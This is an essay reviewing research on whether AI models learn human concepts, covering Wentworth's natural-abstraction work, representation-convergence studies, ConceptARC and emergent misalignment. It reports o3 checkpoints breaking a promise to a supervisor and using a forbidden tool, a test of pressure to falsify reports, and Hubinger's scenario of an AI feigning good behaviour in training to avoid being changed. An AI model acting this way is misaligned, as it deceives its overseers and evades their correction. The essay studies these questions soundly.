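The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

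| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. A checkpoint's beliefs about its grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

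The trend was clear on only two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. The researchers also tested the method on a different model that they had deliberately trained to please users, but on three of four evaluations it found that this model leaned slightly towards the grader instead. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, but the method may also be somewhat biased towards finding loyalty to graders.

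The study isn't a direct test of Wentworth's proposal either, since o3's graders weren't meant to measure human values in general. Still, the trend is what you would expect if the window closes as training continues. Højmark and colleagues call the grader, the user and the developer natural abstractions that any capable model has strong reason to represent. If they are right, the hypothesis makes alignment by default less likely, because a model that already has a compact concept of its grader needs few extra bits to predict it. With 5 extra bits instead of 100, the window in the first toy example would close after about 200 ratings.

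### Understanding without caring

A good concept of human values could also help an AI deceive people. In the comments on *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that natural abstractions make it less likely that an AI trained to pursue some goal *X* will end up pursuing a rough approximation of *X*. If *X* is a natural abstraction, the AI will probably have learned *X* itself, so it has little reason to settle on an approximation.

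Evolution looks like a counterexample, since it selected people for reproductive success and they mostly pursue other things. Wentworth replied that evolution had only about 30,000 genes to work with, each with a fairly simple function, which is far too few to encode a concept like reproductive success.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered that an AI might store *X* in its model of the world and not in its goal. Such an AI would understand exactly what its developers wanted while wanting something else. It could then behave well during training so they wouldn't change it, and act on its own goal later. Hubinger thought natural abstractions might even make this more likely. Once an AI has a concept of what its developers want, one of the simplest ways for training to make the AI use that concept may be to make it want to satisfy them for strategic reasons.

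Wentworth mostly agreed, though he saw deception as a problem with the training objective. The experiment on o3 can't show which motive o3's later checkpoints had, because an AI would count as siding with the grader whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or sought that approval to protect some other goal.

### How precise does the goal have to be?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth argues that an AI's ontology affects how hard it is to avoid the errors that matter if human values are fragile. If human concepts take a long description in that ontology, developers need very high precision to instil them. A 20-bit description picks out one concept from about a million, so a modest amount of evidence can identify it, whereas a million-bit description would leave vastly more room for error.

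In the extreme case, no faithful translation would fit inside the AI, and an AI that cared about "humans" might replace them with something that took fewer resources and still met its own definition. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in that case. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI ontologies. If the translation is short, several approaches become possible again, including teaching an AI human values, getting it to follow instructions as people mean them, and making it corrigible (willing to accept correction).

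A short translation doesn't have to be perfect. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth distinguishes a goal that is slightly wrong everywhere from one that is badly wrong somewhere. Let *U* be what people want and *V* the AI's goal, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If *x* is the best option according to *V* and *y* is the best according to *U*, then

*U*(*x*) ≥ *V*(*x*) − ε ≥ *V*(*y*) − ε ≥ *U*(*y*) − 2ε

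So the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best possible one, however hard it optimises. But if *V* is almost perfect for a million ordinary options and rates one terrible option far too highly, a powerful optimiser will choose that option. Value fragility is a worry about this second kind of error, such as a goal that leaves out boredom. An AI's concept of "person" can therefore be a little fuzzy, as long as it doesn't fail badly in unfamiliar situations.

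In a reply to Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he expects AIs to share some concepts with people, such as "electron". He expects larger differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what people find easy depends on how their minds work. An AI that doesn't experience effort might have no such concept and instead sort problems by which of seven methods can solve them. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

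That seems right about many values, since people care about their own pain and happiness and about having control over their futures. But an AI can learn facts about human minds without having a similar mind. As another commenter argued, an efficient way for any system to predict people well is to represent what they are trying to achieve, and perhaps how their values will change as they grow older. This is a good reason to expect an AI to have some representation of human values, but that representation may not be short, and it may not extend to new situations as a person's own judgement would.

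Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even when a short translation exists. He guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about this. Wentworth said he doubted that guess, because he doesn't expect such training to work either.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth instead proposes finding the right concept inside an AI and setting it as the goal directly, which he calls retargeting the search. He hopes that capable AIs will contain a general-purpose search process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers would learn to read the AI's concepts, choose a suitable one as the target, and write it into the search process. Since they wouldn't use ratings to set the goal, the AI wouldn't learn to pursue the raters' mistakes.

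Current tools can't do this reliably. Researchers can edit some of the concepts in a network by adjusting its weights, but the components they edit usually represent several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers decide in advance to treat, for example, neurons or directions in a network's activity as the units of representation. He wants a theory of which units are natural, and he intends his work on natural latents to supply part of it.

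The plan also depends on the AI having a search process with a replaceable goal. Critics think values are more likely to be spread throughout a mind, as they are in people. With enough neuroscience, you might be able to edit someone's brain so that they work on a maths problem for ten minutes. Making that problem the purpose of their life would be much harder, because their habits, principles and friendships would soon lead them back to other things. An AI might likewise pursue a new goal for a single task without changing its long-term goals.

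## Evidence on whether AIs learn human concepts

Researchers have looked for similarity between AI models, similarity between models and people, and signs that models use human concepts in their reasoning. These results are easy to confuse. Two models can encode the same data in similar ways without either encoding it as a person does, and a model can group things as people do without using those groups to solve problems.

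Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain part of the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity appears in a system whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The pattern might stand for "dog", with occasional mistakes, or for "dog or badly lit horse", with none. Correlations can't show which is right, because both descriptions fit every case. They argue that you have to look at how the rest of the system uses the pattern. A good test of a shared concept would therefore alter the concept inside a model and check whether the model's behaviour changes as you would expect from that concept. Few experiments so far do this.

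### Wentworth's own experiments

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth planned to build an "abstraction thermometer", an instrument for measuring the abstractions in an environment. He would start with detailed simulations of physical systems, checking whether a short summary of a system contained everything that mattered at a distance and whether people recognised what was in it. He would then train various learners in environments whose abstractions he already knew, and look for those abstractions inside the learners. Finally, he would use the thermometer on the real world and see whether it detected things like trees and cars.

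Computing abstractions exactly is intractable in general, so Wentworth began with an approximation. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), he simulated a network of 50,000 variables on a flat mesh, each a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise. He picked two distant patches of 109 and 129 variables and calculated how each variable in one varied with each variable in the other. He then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to count the separate quantities that linked the patches. There were at most seven, and probably only three.

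He repeated this with the first patch and a third one elsewhere in the network. About three quantities were again enough, and two of them were almost identical to two from the first comparison, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging a patch added variables to its boundary without making the summary longer. As the hypothesis predicts, the summary was short, and much of it stayed the same when the first patch was compared with a different one.

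The result depends on the network's layout. Wentworth chose a flat mesh because most things in physical space are far apart. In random networks where any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 quantities and matched less reliably. The simulation also contained no learner, and nothing in it corresponded to an everyday concept. It supports the claim that some systems have short summaries, but doesn't test whether minds use them.

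His next attempts had mixed results. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but he reported in comments on *The Plan 2022 Update* that this "basically did not work". A test on image-generating networks went better. Wentworth measured how each part of a picture responded to small changes in the network's internal settings, and found that distant parts mostly depended on the same few settings. When two separately trained networks produced roughly the same picture, the ways it could vary were also roughly the same in both. He called this rough heuristic testing because he hadn't carefully derived the predictions from his theory.

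Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) that no major experiments had followed in the almost two years since Wentworth announced the project, although experiments were the original reason for developing the theory. Wentworth had already written in his 2022 update that theory was moving faster than he had expected and practice more slowly, and that this could be a sign of a theory losing touch with reality. Most of the relevant evidence since then has come from people who were not testing his theory.

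### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. A representation here is the list of numbers a network produces at some layer when it processes an input. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and matching captions to language models, and found that the two kinds of model represented the same items more similarly as they became more capable.

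The later dispute is mostly about how to measure similarity. *Nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how much the lists of the *k* items closest to each item overlap between models. It is a local measure that ignores exact distances. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the models' whole tables of similarities between items and gives a score from 0 to 1, so it is global and depends on exact distances.

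*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. The chance level of CKA rises with the length of the lists of numbers relative to the number of items. The expected neighbour overlap between two unrelated models doesn't depend on their size. It is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours among *n* items, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. But researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more pairs of layers. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and two with 80 layers each have 6,400.

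To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recorded how high the best match rose anyway. If *s* is the real score and *c* is a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

max(0, (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*))

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.35, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Calibration lowers the small pair's score to 0.23 and the large pair's to 0.20, so the large pair no longer looks more alike. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated real models, the growth of global similarity with size largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were near neighbours, but not on the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near which, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

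Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold for the best match over all layers rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, which depends on that model alone. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop without comparing the models with each other. When they chose a layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its original direction. So nobody has yet shown whether global similarity grows with model size.

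Models may also agree on overall structure beyond close neighbours, but one measure of this mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour measure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) connected all the items in each model's representation using the shortest possible set of links. Larger models agreed more on which items these links connected, even after calibration, but the trend flattened as the researchers required closer agreement on the links' lengths. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

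Agreement about which items are neighbours is some evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, since a learner that places dogs near other dogs has much of what it needs for a concept of a dog. But the measures describe the space of items as a whole, and don't show that it divides into separate concepts or that any one concept in one model matches a single concept in another.

Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Among the 14 smaller models, untrained versions with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Their neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 against 0.435. An untrained network has no concepts, so high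 raw scores can result simply from models having similar designs and processing the same text. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper also reports much higher CKA scores for trained models, from 0.830 on easy questions to 0.897 on hard ones.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% it would have scored by always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the information the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of the models' answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one. The models seem to share some information about whether they are right, but it had little effect on their answers.

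### Human concepts in puzzles

Researchers can test the use of human concepts more directly with ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of these puzzles based on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

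The most recent study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), tested models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it had understood each rule either fully or not at all, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. If its mistakes had been spread at random over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual result lies between these, which suggests that the model often found a rule that was only partly right.

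It solved 83% of the grids about the concept of a centre, but only 36% of those about sameness and 33% of those about counting. The answers to the counting puzzles were shown as stripes drawn over the grid, which may have made the puzzles harder for reasons unrelated to counting. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, so the scores don't show what the strongest closed models can do.

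They also recorded the activity in Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read each puzzle's examples. They measured how often the activity for two puzzles of the same type was more similar than the activity for two of different types, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the layer where the grouping was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. For puzzles built around the same ConceptARC concept, it was 64.5%. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered the 73.4% figure only to 71.6%.

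So the model grouped the puzzles more by what it had to do to solve them than by the idea the designers had in mind. That grouping isn't necessarily alien, because "move" and "recolour" are human concepts too, and a person might well sort the puzzles the same way. Mondorf and colleagues also didn't alter these representations to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not rely on them.

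In an earlier study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues found that models sometimes reached correct answers using unintended rules. They gave three models the original ConceptARC puzzles and asked each for its rule in words as well as its answer. With the grids written as numbers and programming tools available, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, and about 7% for people.

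One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary. People never saw those numbers, so they couldn't have used the same shortcut. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. The real difference between models and people is therefore probably smaller than the measured one, though the format alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

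When o3 was given the puzzles as pictures, however, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%. Scores can therefore understate or overstate a model's grasp of human concepts.

### Good and bad conduct

Experiments with coloured grids provide little evidence about the concepts that matter most for human values. Betley and colleagues studied something closer to these concepts in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and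 the resulting model did not give hostile answers.

The control suggests that training had strengthened something more like "acting with bad intent" than "writing faulty code". Researchers at OpenAI later found a likely mechanism (Wang et al., *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A pattern of activity, strongest on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced bad behaviour, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced it. Landau and Keren's argument calls for this kind of intervention, and the results are good evidence that these models have a fairly compact concept of bad conduct that overlaps with ours.

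It is weaker evidence about goals. The model that Betley and colleagues trained still behaved well most of the time, and Wang and colleagues could undo the misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples. That looks more like a role that training can switch on and off than a lasting aim. The experiments on o3's loyalty to its grader are better evidence of what a model is trying to achieve. A concept of a villain is also much simpler than a concept of everything people value.

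### Does the concept depend on the observer?

If today's models share many human concepts, the reason might be that they resemble us. Harwood (2024) argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when two minds use the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory has no need to generalise, because it can store a separate response to every situation.

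Harwood's most telling example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The other scores points for making the outer rim white and the inner square black. Both see the same grid and have the same limits on memory, but the first will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". Harwood says that a defender could restrict the hypothesis to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, but the hypothesis would then come close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

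A defender who replied to the post accepted only one of these restrictions, that the minds must interact with mostly the same environment. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once science had advanced enough. The defender argued that differences in goals shouldn't matter either, as long as the goals reward general-purpose abilities and the system acquires them. Finding that capable systems with different goals didn't converge would, the defender added, be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. Weaker systems might each use only some of the natural abstractions but should still draw on the same discrete set.

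On this view, a mind can do without natural abstractions only by using vastly more computation, such as simulating the world particle by particle, or by making worse predictions. The players of the pixel game can avoid each other's concepts because the game is small and their goals are narrow. Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

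Wentworth had given a similar answer earlier that year, in a conversation that Soto (2024) published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful concept to someone who cares about large-scale patterns in a gas, but not to someone who cares about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be natural for the second person, because they are what can be predicted about the gas's later state from earlier measurements. Some critics object that an observer must first choose how coarsely to describe the gas. That choice matters over very short times, but over longer ones chaos leaves few alternatives.

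The reply works well for gases and less well for concepts that depend on a way of life. On a shared board, each player learns the other's categories because the other player is part of its environment. An AI surrounded by people would have the same reason to learn human concepts, including many it would never have formed alone. It would know these as facts about people, as a player knows "rim" as a fact about its opponent. It might need long study to understand them correctly, just as people took years to work out what honeybees' dances mean.

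Nearly all the experiments on trained models use models whose training data already reflects human concepts. Current models learn from text that people wrote and pictures that people chose to take, and the captions used to compare vision and language models put human categories into words. Two such models could agree because they both copied our concepts, even if the structure of the world doesn't lead learners to any particular set. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models on data that people had not already described, such as raw sensor readings or simulated physics. Wentworth proposed a similar experiment in 2021.

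Where an AI's human concepts came from may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether today's language models have them, but it matters more for systems that learn increasingly from their own experience. If the structure of the world leads learners to human concepts, further learning should preserve or sharpen them, but if a system got them from human text, it could gradually replace them with others that suit its tasks better.
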